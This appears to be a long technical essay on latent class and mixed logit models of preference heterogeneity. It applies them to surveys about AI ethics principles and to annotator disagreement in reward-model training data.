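If the analyst knew everyone's class, they could fit an ordinary logit to each one. If they knew each class's coefficients, they could work out who probably belonged to it. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between these two problems. Pacifico and Yoo, in *lclogit*, a program for latent class models, implement it as follows:

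1. Split the people at random into $C$ groups, fit a logit to each, and start with equal class shares.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class, given their choices: $h_{nc}=\pi_c P_n(\beta_c)/\sum_k\pi_k P_n(\beta_k)$, where $P_n(\beta_c)$ is the product in the first formula.
3. Refit each class's logit to everybody's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that class. Set the class's share to the average of these probabilities.
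4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes.

Suppose everyone compares four pairs of assistants that differ only in whether they ask first. Half the people pick the asking assistant all four times, and the other half pick it once. The algorithm starts with one class that picks it 70 per cent of the time and another that picks it 40 per cent of the time. Someone who picked it four times then has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first class, and someone who picked it once has an 18 per cent chance. Refitting with these probabilities as weights changes the two classes' rates to 88 and 33 per cent. After a second round, the rates are 99 and 26 per cent, and each class has half the people.

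The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. In the example, if both classes start at 60 per cent, everybody is equally likely to belong to either. Both classes then move to the overall average of 62.5 per cent and stay there, so the analyst sees no disagreement. Analysts usually guard against this by running the algorithm from many starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. Vij and Hess (2026), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, also used their two-class results as a starting point for the three-class model, and so on.

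Estimates for small classes can also be too extreme. In the example, the first class's coefficient would grow without limit because its members never pick the other assistant. In a real study, the members of a very small class may agree about something by chance, and the model will then estimate a very strong preference.

### How many classes?

The analyst has to choose the number of classes. Adding one never makes the best possible fit worse, so fit alone can't settle the matter, and Greene and Hensher explain that the usual likelihood tests don't apply. Analysts instead use criteria that penalise extra parameters. The most common one, according to Yoo (2020), in *lclogit2*, is the Bayesian information criterion,

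$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+m\ln N,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $m$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the sample size. The lowest value wins. The Akaike criterion (AIC) uses a smaller penalty, $2m$, and a stricter version of BIC called CAIC uses $m(1+\ln N)$.

Information criteria can disagree widely on the number of classes. Pacifico and Yoo fitted models with two to ten classes to the choices of 100 electricity customers. CAIC was lowest for five classes and BIC for seven. Their figures imply that AIC was lowest for ten, the most they tried, which would leave an average of ten customers per class. The nine-class model may also have stopped at a poor solution, since the ninth class raised the log-likelihood by only 2.5, while the tenth raised it by 18.8.

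Many analysts also consider whether they can interpret the classes. Vij and Hess preferred four classes to five partly for this reason. This is sensible, but a plausible explanation of each class is weak evidence that the classes exist, because people are good at finding explanations.

### Eleven principles and four classes

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a latent class model to study what people want from AI. The 829 participants came from the United States (246), Germany (228), China (205) and Australia (150). The researchers took eleven ethical principles from a review of 84 published frameworks and described each in two or three short lines. For example, privacy meant that the system respects users' privacy and protects their data, and responsibility meant that the developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and support whistle-blowers.

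Each participant imagined one of three settings, chosen at random: medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank loan application, or a course taught by AI. They then chose between two AI systems eleven times, and each system had four of the principles.

The table gives the coefficients from a pooled logit and from the latent class model. Solidarity is the baseline, so its coefficient is zero by definition. Carroll and colleagues chose the class names after seeing the results.

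| Principle | Everyone | Privacy-centric (13%) | Balanced moderates (32%) | Ethically disengaged (47%) | Safety conscious (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
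| Responsibility | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Dignity | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Sustainability | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Solidarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pooled results, privacy comes first, followed by fairness and transparency, but no class has this ranking. Privacy comes first overall mainly because 13 per cent of people care about it a great deal, while the balanced moderates rank it fourth.

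The pooled logit also understates how much the average person cares about avoiding harm (non-maleficence). If we average the four classes' coefficients, weighted by class size, non-maleficence comes third at 0.25 and transparency falls to fifth at 0.22. Most of the support for non-maleficence comes from the safety-conscious class, whose choices are often nearly certain, and a pooled logit gives less weight to such people.

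The setting also affected what people prioritised and which class they seemed to belong to. Non-maleficence was more important than average in the medical setting, and fairness ranked first in the bank loan setting. The safety-conscious class made up about 17 per cent of participants in the medical setting and 4 per cent in the financial one. Since Carroll and colleagues assigned the settings at random, the same person might have been safety conscious in the first and a balanced moderate in the second. Despite its name, the class partly describes a situation rather than a type of person.

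Here is how well each model fitted.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 11 | −6,151 | 12,324 | 12,403 |
| Mixed logit | 11 | −6,227 | 12,476 | 12,554 |
| Logit with effects of country and setting | 66 | −6,029 | 12,190 | 12,660 |
| Latent class model | 47 | −5,860 | 11,813 | 12,148 |

(Carroll and colleagues list 11 parameters for the latent class model, but its AIC implies 47, which is the right number for four classes.)

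The latent class model clearly fits better than the pooled logit, but the number of classes is less certain. Carroll and colleagues set $N$ in the BIC to the 9,119 choices instead of the 829 people. A fifth class would add 12 parameters, so it had to raise the log-likelihood by at least 55 to lower the BIC. If they had counted people, as Pacifico and Yoo do, an increase of 41 would have been enough.

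The study doesn't show that a latent class model describes these people better than a mixed logit. Carroll and colleagues say that their mixed logit did not improve the fit, perhaps because of "factors such as sampling", so its complexity was not worthwhile. But a mixed logit with normal coefficients becomes the pooled logit when all its standard deviations are zero, so its best fit can't be worse than the pooled logit's. Its log-likelihood was 76 points lower, which suggests that the estimation failed. The number of parameters is also suspicious, because giving each of the ten free principles a mean and a standard deviation would take 21 parameters instead of 11.

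### Who are the 47 per cent?

Carroll and colleagues say that the largest class has no specific preference except for responsibility. They suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI, and that regulation and legal liability might satisfy them. This is a lot to infer from a coefficient of 0.10. If two systems differ only in that one has responsibility and the other has solidarity, people in this class pick the first 52.5 per cent of the time. Even if one system has the four principles they like most and the other has the four they like least, they pick the first only 55 per cent of the time. If a class had no preferences, ten independent tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one result this significant.

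The name "ethically disengaged" may also be unfair. Every system had exactly four principles, so the experiment could show which principles people prefer but not whether they want any. Someone who considers all eleven equally important would get the same zeros as someone who doesn't care about ethics.

Other researchers might call this a "garbage class". *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* describes how analysts use such classes to identify respondents who give poor-quality answers, and adds one to a mixed logit. In four existing choice experiments, adding it had the same effect as finding and excluding those respondents by hand.

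Some of the answers may be of poor quality. The only attention check came at the start of the survey. The Chinese and Australian participants came from different survey panels, and about 64 per cent of the Chinese participants were in the largest class, compared with about 35 per cent of the Australians. Carroll and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to culture, but the panels may have differed in how carefully people answered.

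The class could also contain people with strong but varied preferences who fit none of the other classes. A few extra questions would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | Same choice when a pair is repeated | Choice when one system has an extra principle | Choice when one system is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values all the principles equally | About half the time | The one with more | The cheaper one |
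| Doesn't care about the principles | About half the time | Either | The cheaper one |
| Clicks at random | About half the time | Either | Either |
| Has preferences but answers inconsistently | Somewhat more than half | Usually the one with more | Usually the cheaper one |
| Has strong preferences unlike the others' | Nearly always | The one with more | The cheaper one |

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022) say in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* that the two most common checks of this kind are repeated pairs and pairs with an obviously better option. Carroll and colleagues generated every pair at random and included neither check.

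Inattentive people don't always answer at random, however. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something?*, identified them by checking who had not watched a survey's information videos to the end. Their choices tended to be noisier but were also more sensitive to cost, perhaps because price is easy to understand without the videos. So a latent class model may put some inattentive respondents in classes that seem to have clear preferences.

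Researchers can also ask people about their attitudes and compare the answers between classes. Vij and Hess did this with 996 Australian employees who had chosen between jobs with different pay and rules about working from home. Two classes, with 29 and 25 per cent of the sample, placed no significant value on being allowed to work from home. Employees in the first saw fewer benefits for productivity and wellbeing. Those in the second worried more about relationships with colleagues and supervisors, and Vij and Hess conclude that these worries explain their choices.

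That conclusion is doubtful, because people in the second class probably weren't reading the questions. They didn't respond to pay either. Their pay coefficient implies that they would choose a job with an extra $10,000 a year only about 51 per cent of the time. They also agreed with statements in favour of working from home slightly more than one of the classes that valued it did, while agreeing most with the statements against it.

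### One bell curve or two camps?

The choice between a mixed logit and a latent class model can change basic findings, such as how many people want an assistant to ask first. All three distributions below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Coefficient on asking first | People in favour | Pick the asking assistant once | Pick it twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69% | 60% | 40% |
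| Two equal classes, at 1.5 and −0.5 | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| Two equal classes, centred on 1.37 and −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.5 inside each | 61% | 60% | 40% |

A default of asking would suit more than two thirds of people under the normal distribution, but only half if people fall into two classes and are identical within each. One or two choices per person hardly distinguish these cases, so without longer series of choices, an analyst's answer will depend mostly on the model.

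A latent class model isn't safer just because it assumes no particular shape. If the true distribution were the normal one, a model with two classes would find groups close to 1.5 and −0.5, because these reproduce its mean and standard deviation. The analyst would then report a divided public when most people were somewhere in the middle. In his lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene says the classes can be real groups or a rough approximation to a continuous distribution. The analyst can't tell from a latent class model which interpretation applies.

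### Fit and prediction

Greene and Hensher compared a latent class model with a mixed logit using 274 drivers in New Zealand, who each made 16 choices between three types of road. The log-likelihood was −4,095 for the pooled logit, −3,595 for the mixed logit and −3,533 for a model with three latent classes. The latent class model fitted best, but it used 23 parameters and the mixed logit only 7. On these figures, the latent class model has a better BIC than the mixed logit if $N$ is the number of drivers, but a worse one if $N$ is the number of choices.

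The mixed logit was also unusually restrictive. Only the coefficients on travel time varied between drivers, and the researchers tied the spread of those coefficients to their mean so that no driver could prefer a longer journey. A more flexible mixed logit might have outperformed the latent class model.

Both models fitted far better than the pooled logit, but they made very different predictions. The mixed logit predicted that a 50% increase in travel time on two-lane roads would reduce the share of drivers choosing those roads by 9.3 percentage points, while the latent class model predicted a reduction of 3.0 points. Greene and Hensher concluded that neither model was clearly better.

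A better fit may not improve prediction. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, tested both kinds of model on 11,346 journeys by 400 people and on choices between COVID-19 vaccines by 2,147 people in the UK. They set aside a fifth of the people, and the last choice of everyone else, for testing. Both models fitted the data better than simpler logits, but neither predicted new people's choices better or gave more accurate market shares. The models improved prediction only when the researchers used a person's earlier choices to predict that person's next one.

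The table of distributions shows why. All three give a new user a 60 per cent chance of picking the asking assistant, as would a pooled logit. The models differ in how they explain repeated choices by one person, and a forecast for a new user doesn't use such choices. A company that only wants to predict sales to new customers may therefore not need either model. A developer who wants to know whether a default will annoy a third of users or half of them does need one, but can't choose between them by comparing the accuracy of these forecasts.

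### Preferences that don't come in bundles

Latent classes also force preferences into bundles. In Carroll and colleagues' results, one class cares most about privacy and another about avoiding harm, but no class cares intensely about both. Some people may care intensely about both, and the model still has to assign them to one of its classes.

In *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, Hancock and Buckell (2025) warn that a strong disagreement about one attribute can determine the classes and hide disagreements about the others. Suppose patients differ most about cost, and some also ignore a treatment's side effects. If those who ignore side effects are equally common among thrifty and extravagant patients, a two-class model will separate the patients by cost, and both classes will seem to care about side effects.

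A discrete mixture model avoids this by giving each attribute its own classes. One person might have a high coefficient on privacy and a low one on avoiding harm, and another might have high coefficients on both. With two possible values for each of Carroll and colleagues' ten free coefficients, the model could describe 1,024 types of person with about 30 parameters, fewer than the 47 they needed for four types. The standard version assumes that a person's coefficients are independent across attributes. Hancock and Buckell relax this assumption by estimating extra parameters that make some combinations more common. Their model includes both the standard version and the latent class model as special cases, and it fitted much better than latent class models in two studies of smoking.

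Hancock and Buckell also object to naming classes. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class, but readers tend to imagine a named class as a definite group of people. It would help to report how probable each person's most likely class is. In Pacifico and Yoo's five-class model of electricity customers, that probability averaged 96 per cent, so those classes were quite distinct.

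Another way to loosen the classes is to let people within each one differ. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* describes such a hybrid, in which each class has its own distribution of coefficients:

$$P_n=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\beta^{\top}x_{nt}\big)\Big]f_c(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The last row of the table of distributions is an example. It has two camps, but some people in the camp that dislikes being asked are close to neutral or slightly in favour, so the total in favour is 61 per cent.

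The hybrid also helps to distinguish people who ignore an attribute from people who care about it only a little. Many researchers have estimated how many people ignore an attribute by including a class whose coefficient on it is fixed at zero. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2012) consider this misguided, because people with a weak preference can end up in that class. They propose a hybrid that allows for both groups.

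Realistic models of this kind need a lot of data. With Carroll and colleagues' eleven principles, a mixed logit would have 21 parameters with uncorrelated coefficients and 66 if all of them could be correlated. A latent class model needs 12 more parameters for each additional class, and a small class provides little data for estimating them. The safety-conscious class, for example, amounts to about 66 people. A hybrid model adds standard deviations for every class.

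A latent class model is better when people fall into a few groups, each with its own set of preferences, and the survey includes enough choices per person to detect those groups. A mixed logit is better when preferences vary gradually. When the analyst can't tell which is the case, it is best to fit both models and report how much the conclusion changes.

### Reward models with latent classes

The same idea works for reward models if each class $c$ has its own reward function $r_c$ instead of a list of coefficients. The early method *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm to sort annotators into groups and learn a reward model for each. It then trains a single language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

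In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a small language model to represent each of 21 annotators by a list of 16 numbers, sorted the annotators into two groups with similar lists, and trained a separate reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of choices, compared with 52.1 per cent for a pooled model. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so all three models had learned very little, and the paper gives no margins of error.

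The groups may be due to chance. In an earlier run that represented each annotator with eight numbers, the most similar pair reported had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and if the numbers were random, we would expect about one pair to be at least that similar. With 16 numbers per annotator, the most similar pair reported was a different one, with a similarity of only 0.45.

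Identifying groups reliably doesn't determine what an AI system should do when they disagree. A developer might try to be fair by choosing the response whose lowest score across groups is highest, but comparisons between responses don't show which group is worst off. Suppose one group's reward model gives responses A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another group's gives them 0 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the developer would choose B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 1 for B, so the developer would choose A. To use this rule, the developer must first decide what counts as zero for each group, for example by measuring gains relative to the original language model.

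Carroll and colleagues' results show how much the choice of rule can matter. If a developer can offer either strong privacy or full legal responsibility for malfunctions, but not both, the ethically disengaged and safety-conscious classes slightly prefer responsibility, by 0.09 and 0.04. The balanced moderates prefer privacy by 0.10 and the privacy-centric class by 1.30. A majority vote would choose responsibility, because the first two classes make up 55 per cent of people. Maximising average utility would favour privacy by a wide margin, provided that utilities are comparable between classes. If the ethically disengaged, who are 47 per cent of people, were clicking at random and the developer left them out, the vote would also choose privacy, because 85 per cent of the remaining people would be in classes that prefer it.

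## How many choices per person are needed to detect disagreement?

Two choices per person are enough to detect disagreement, but describing it takes many more. The first section described two populations that split 60 to 40 between two assistants, A and B. In one, everyone picks A six times in ten, and in the other, 60 per cent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each person chooses once, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. If each person makes two independent choices, 36 per cent of the first population pick A both times, compared with 60 per cent of the second.

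A third possibility is that 20 per cent of people always want A and the rest have no preference, but pick at random because the survey makes them choose. A then gets 20 per cent plus half of 80 per cent, which is again 60 per cent.

| Share of people who | Everyone leans towards A | Two camps | Most have no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick A when asked once | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pick A twice when asked twice | 36% | 60% | 40% |
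| Change their answer | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| Say "no preference" if they can | 0% | 0% | 80% |

### What repeats and ties add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this example into a general result. They define a person's lean as their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. The average lean is $\mu$, the variance of the lean between people is $\tau$, and the share of answers that would be "no preference" is $\alpha$. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but fit every combination of the other two that satisfies

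$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

In the example $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range.

Asking the same people twice determines $\tau$, because

$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person changes their answer})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two different people disagree 48 per cent of the time in all three populations. Subtracting the third row of the table from this figure gives 0, 48 and 8 percentage points, so $\tau$ is 0, 0.96 and 0.16.

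We can apply this formula to the five-value study by Mitic and colleagues, in which 11.5 per cent of participants changed their answer about the resignation letter and 64 per cent of the consistent ones chose the helpful response. If we count each changed answer as half a vote for each side, two people would disagree about 47 per cent of the time. That is 35 points higher than the rate at which participants changed their own answers, and it gives a $\tau$ of about 0.71 out of a possible 0.94. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people, although some participants may have remembered their first answer and repeated it.

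Repeats can't replace a "no preference" option. If everyone had no preference 80 per cent of the time and preferred A otherwise, repeated forced choices would look exactly like those in the first column. Saravanan and colleagues point out that the right response depends on which case is true. A developer can average out noise, should consider personalising the system if people have lasting differences, and needs to ask a better question if they have no preference. In the team's simulations, reliably identifying all three cases required both repeats and a "no preference" option.

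### How many people, and how many answers each?

A dozen people who each answer twice would be enough to detect the two camps, since none of them would change their answer. The disagreement in the last column is harder to detect. The table below gives the approximate numbers needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Answers per person | People | Total answers |
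|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | – |
| 2 | 280 | 560 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 |

More answers per person make the test more efficient, because five answers give ten pairs to compare and two give only one. But 15 people can't represent a country, so a survey that also has to estimate averages needs more people.

Learning how opinions are distributed takes more choices per person than detecting that people disagree. The previous section compared a bell curve of opinion about asking first with two equal classes that had the same mean and spread. If everyone makes four choices, 25 per cent of people in the bell-curve population pick the asking assistant exactly twice, compared with 23 per cent in the two-class population. If everyone makes ten, 14 per cent of the bell-curve population pick it exactly six times, compared with 8 per cent of the two-class population. The second figure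 is lower because the two-class population has few people in the middle. A few hundred respondents would be enough to detect that difference.

### Can one choice per person ever be enough?

Varying the options can partly make up for having only one choice per person. Suppose some people see a discount on B worth 2 units of utility. If everyone has the same mild lean towards A, the discount reduces A's share from 60 to 17 per cent. If 60 per cent of people prefer A by 5 units and the rest prefer B by 5, the discount reduces A's share only from 60 to 57 per cent. In 2012 the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved that researchers can use this kind of variation to identify the whole distribution of coefficients in a logit model if attributes such as price vary continuously.

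The result relies on the logit model's assumption about noise. Identical people could also produce the 57 per cent if each person's mood swung between strongly favouring A and strongly favouring B. The logit model assumes this doesn't happen, but asking people the same question twice would test it. The proof also doesn't cover features that an assistant either has or lacks, such as asking before it acts. Reward-model data are even further from the proof's conditions, because nobody has varied the features of the texts systematically.

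Another solution is to show each person three options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparing two responses may not be enough when groups with different preferences are mixed, and that developers need three-way ("ternary") or other richer feedback.

The three assistants from the first section show why a third option helps. Suppose half of one population ranks them always-asking, sometimes-asking, never-asking, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them sometimes, always, never, and the other half the reverse. Every comparison of two assistants splits evenly in both populations. But if people pick their favourite of all three, nobody in the first population picks the sometimes-asking assistant, while half of the second does. The sometimes-asking assistant is a compromise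 that everyone in the first population ranks second, whereas half of the second population ranks it first and the other half ranks it last.

### Comparing groups

The simplest way to look for disagreement in a conjoint survey is to estimate AMCEs separately for groups, such as younger and older people. This works even with one choice per person, but only if the researchers measured the characteristic that divides people. If the two camps in the first example were young and old, one age group would always choose A and the other never would. If the camps were unrelated to age, both age groups would choose A about 60 per cent of the time and appear to agree.

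Group AMCEs can mislead even when researchers measure the right groups. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that the sign, size and significance of a difference between groups' AMCEs can depend on which level the analyst chose as the baseline. Suppose a survey produces these marginal means, which measure how often people chose profiles with each level.

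| Assistant | Younger people | Older people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 40% | 60% | −20 |
| Sometimes asks | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| Never asks | 50% | 35% | +15 |

An AMCE compares a level with the baseline, so any disagreement between groups about the baseline affects every other comparison. With "always asks" as the baseline, the AMCE of asking sometimes is +20 for younger people and −5 for older people, so younger people seem to like it more, by 25 points. With "never asks" as the baseline, the AMCE is +10 for younger people and +20 for older people, so older people seem to like it more, by 10 points.

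Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' marginal means directly. In this example, the marginal means for asking sometimes are 60 and 55 per cent, so the groups hardly differ on it. They also recommend a single F-test of whether the groups differ on any level of the attribute, which gives the same result whichever baseline is used. Using marginal means doesn't remove the other problems with group comparisons, such as differences in how carefully each group answers.

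Dividing people into smaller groups soon becomes impractical. In *How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*, Robinson and Duch reanalyse a survey in which 15,536 people in 13 countries chose who should get a COVID-19 vaccine first. On average, right-leaning respondents gave less priority to people on low incomes than left-leaning respondents did, but this difference was much smaller in Brazil, Uganda and India. Estimating results separately for the left and right in each country would take 26 models, each using a fraction of the data. The more groups researchers try, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

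### Estimating effects for one person

Researchers can estimate each attribute's effect for each person instead of for groups. Zhirkov (2022), in *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments*, asked 1,003 Americans to rate 30 hypothetical immigrants from 0 ("definitely not admit") to 10 ("definitely admit"). The profiles had six attributes, and Zhirkov reduced each to two levels for the analysis. After excluding 74 people who gave every immigrant the same rating, Zhirkov ran separate regressions for each person and counted an effect as reliable if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero.

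| Attribute | Reliably in favour | Reliably against | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past immigration violation | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.7% |
| Some college education | 24.0% | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| Good English | 21.3% | 1.2% | 77.5% |
| White | 4.4% | 3.6% | 92.0% |
| Younger | 3.8% | 3.2% | 93.0% |
| Female | 2.7% | 2.9% | 94.4% |

The first three rows show that many people cared about these attributes and hardly anyone had the opposite preference, which an average would hide. There was therefore little conflict about which immigrants were preferable.

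The last row is much weaker evidence. Zhirkov writes that a few people in the sample have reliable preferences about gender. But if nobody cared about gender, about 5 per cent of the estimates would still look reliable by chance, split evenly between the two directions. The actual figure is 5.6 per cent, split almost evenly. The results for age and race are only slightly further from what chance would produce.

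An unreliable estimate also doesn't mean a person is indifferent, although Zhirkov describes the results for the first three attributes as widespread indifference. Suppose someone's ratings vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 30 profiles, an attribute would have to change their rating by about 1.9 points before its effect counted as reliable. Someone who gave college graduates one extra point every time would usually end up in the last column.

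Zhirkov recommends showing each person at least 20 profiles and ideally close to 30, which is about where respondents start to answer carelessly. The survey should also use ratings, because forced choices contain less information. In 15 forced choices between two assistants, about half the pairs include one assistant that asks first and one that doesn't. Even if a person picked the assistant that asks in seven of eight such pairs, the result wouldn't be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because coin flips would produce a result at least that lopsided 7 per cent of the time. To detect that someone picks it 70 per cent of the time, a researcher would need about 47 such pairs, which means more than 90 forced choices instead of the usual ten to twenty.

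Long surveys like this leave little room for other questions, so Robinson and Duch use information from everyone to estimate each person's effects. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts choices from the profiles and from respondents' characteristics, such as age, country and ideology. They use Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained.
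2. For every profile that a person saw, predict their choice with and without the feature of interest.
3. Average the differences over all the profiles that the person saw.

The model can find combinations, such as right-leaning Canadians, that nobody thought to test. But the only information it uses about a person is their measured characteristics. Two people of the same age, country and ideology get the same predictions for the same profiles, even if one always chose the low-income person and the other never did. The method therefore improves on comparing groups but can't find disagreement unrelated to anything in the questionnaire. A mixed logit can, because it uses each person's own choices.

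### Who made the comparisons in reward-model data?

All methods that use a person's own choices require a record of which choices came from the same person. Imai and colleagues describe the annotators behind the three datasets they used to test MixDPO. Dividing the roughly 55,000 comparisons they used from each dataset by its number of annotators gives a rough estimate of how many choices each person made.

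| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | More than 1,500 | About 37 | Demographic details and value profiles |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | At least 17 | Details that allow group comparisons |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | About 115 | About 480 | None for individual comparisons |

The real numbers surely vary a lot between annotators, and several comparisons may come from the same conversation. The Community Alignment figure is a minimum because the team used only the English part, which has fewer annotators than the whole dataset.

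Anthropic's dataset appears to have by far the most choices per person, probably enough to estimate each annotator's preferences separately. But people outside the company have no record of who made each choice, so they can't make these estimates. The dataset also has only 115 annotators, so a view held by 3 per cent of the public would be shared by just three or four of them.

Imai and colleagues treat this dataset as relatively homogeneous, partly because it has no information about differences between annotators. They note that these differences are less observable, but readers could easily conclude that the annotators agreed. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices can't show such agreement.

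### What identities are worth

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a developer needs to know about annotators to train a language model on average utility. It shows that the impossibility results described earlier for anonymous comparisons hold for any continuous curve that relates utility to choice.

A small amount of information already helps. Suppose the developer knows only that certain pairs of comparisons came from the same person. Let $\Delta$ be how much more utility a person gets from one response than from another, with mean $\bar\Delta$ and variance $V$ across people. Ordinary training treats the share of people who choose the first response as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, as if everyone were average. Shirali and colleagues add a correction for disagreement:

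$$P(\text{first response chosen})\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

To estimate $V$, the researchers take the chance that one person would choose the first response twice and subtract the square of the chance of choosing it once. In the opening example, this gives 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the two camps and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for the population in which everyone leans towards A. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at $\bar\Delta$ converts the result from probabilities to utilities. Annotators don't have to repeat any comparison, because the researchers train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person and use it to predict how that person would have answered a repeat.

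The correction assumes that disagreement is mild. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a response and 30 per cent lose 10. Even with the correct mean and variance, the formula predicts that people choose the response 95 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 51 per cent. However, in a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained model towards the responses with the highest average utility.

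With much more information, exact results become possible. Suppose that people fall into a known number of equally common types and that one person of each type judges every pair of responses. The developer can then use only the pairs on which all types agree. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, multiplying over the types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

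The log-odds of a unanimous choice are therefore the sum of everyone's utility differences, which is what the developer wants to know.

Waiting for unanimity wastes most of the data. If ten people represent the 70/30 population, the group agrees only when the seven who gain slightly all reject the response, which happens about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and is sure to reach the right answer with enough data must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem doesn't apply if the developer first trains a separate reward model for each type and averages their scores. That approach uses all the data, but it takes more computation and requires the developer to know each annotator's type.

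The team tested the unanimity method on Anthropic's prompts and responses, with three artificial types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average utility of the three types on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9 per cent. For language models trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. However, the team generated new choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so a developer using human annotators would have to pay for all the discarded answers.

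### Learning about a new user from a few choices

A developer may instead want to predict one new user's preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a neural network to do this from a few of the user's choices, without retraining it for each user. They tested the method with GPT-2, a small language model, on data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the next choice of people who were not in the training data.

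| Example choices | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 61% |
| 8 | 63% | 67% |
| 16 | 63% | 71% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so four choices revealed very little. The test was also easier than predicting preferences about AI, because the model received participants' earlier ratings of every food. It had to learn only how each person weighed two foods when they would get one of them at random. The researchers also pooled several participants and treated them as one new "person", so the results don't show how well the method works for an individual.

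An ordinary logit fitted to enough of one person's choices would recover that person's coefficients, under the assumptions Sun and colleagues make about how people choose. They say that adapting to a new person from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even with unlimited data, but their proof is about a simplified network that combines the examples in a fixed, linear way. Response times may still help when there are few choices, if people who decide quickly really do have stronger preferences.

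### What should a dataset record?

The easiest improvement is to give each annotator a random code and store it with every choice. This raises a privacy concern, because a long series of answers about religion, politics or health could identify someone even without a name, especially if the dataset also includes their age and occupation. A developer can keep the codes private, or publish only pairs of comparisons by the same person with no link to that person's other answers. Such pairs are enough for the correction by Shirali and colleagues, but not for a mixed logit, which works better with longer series.

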